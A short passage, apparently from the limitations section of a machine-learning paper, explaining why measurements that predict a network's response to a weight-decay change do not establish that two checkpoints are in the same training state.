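Measurements that predict a network's response therefore need not show that two networks are in the same training state. The test could have missed a weak effect, since it reliably detected only signals nearly eight times as strong as the one in the real measurements. It also covered only one small network and one task. Even if two checkpoints responded the same way, they would be equivalent only for that change in weight decay over that period, because they could respond differently to another change in training.
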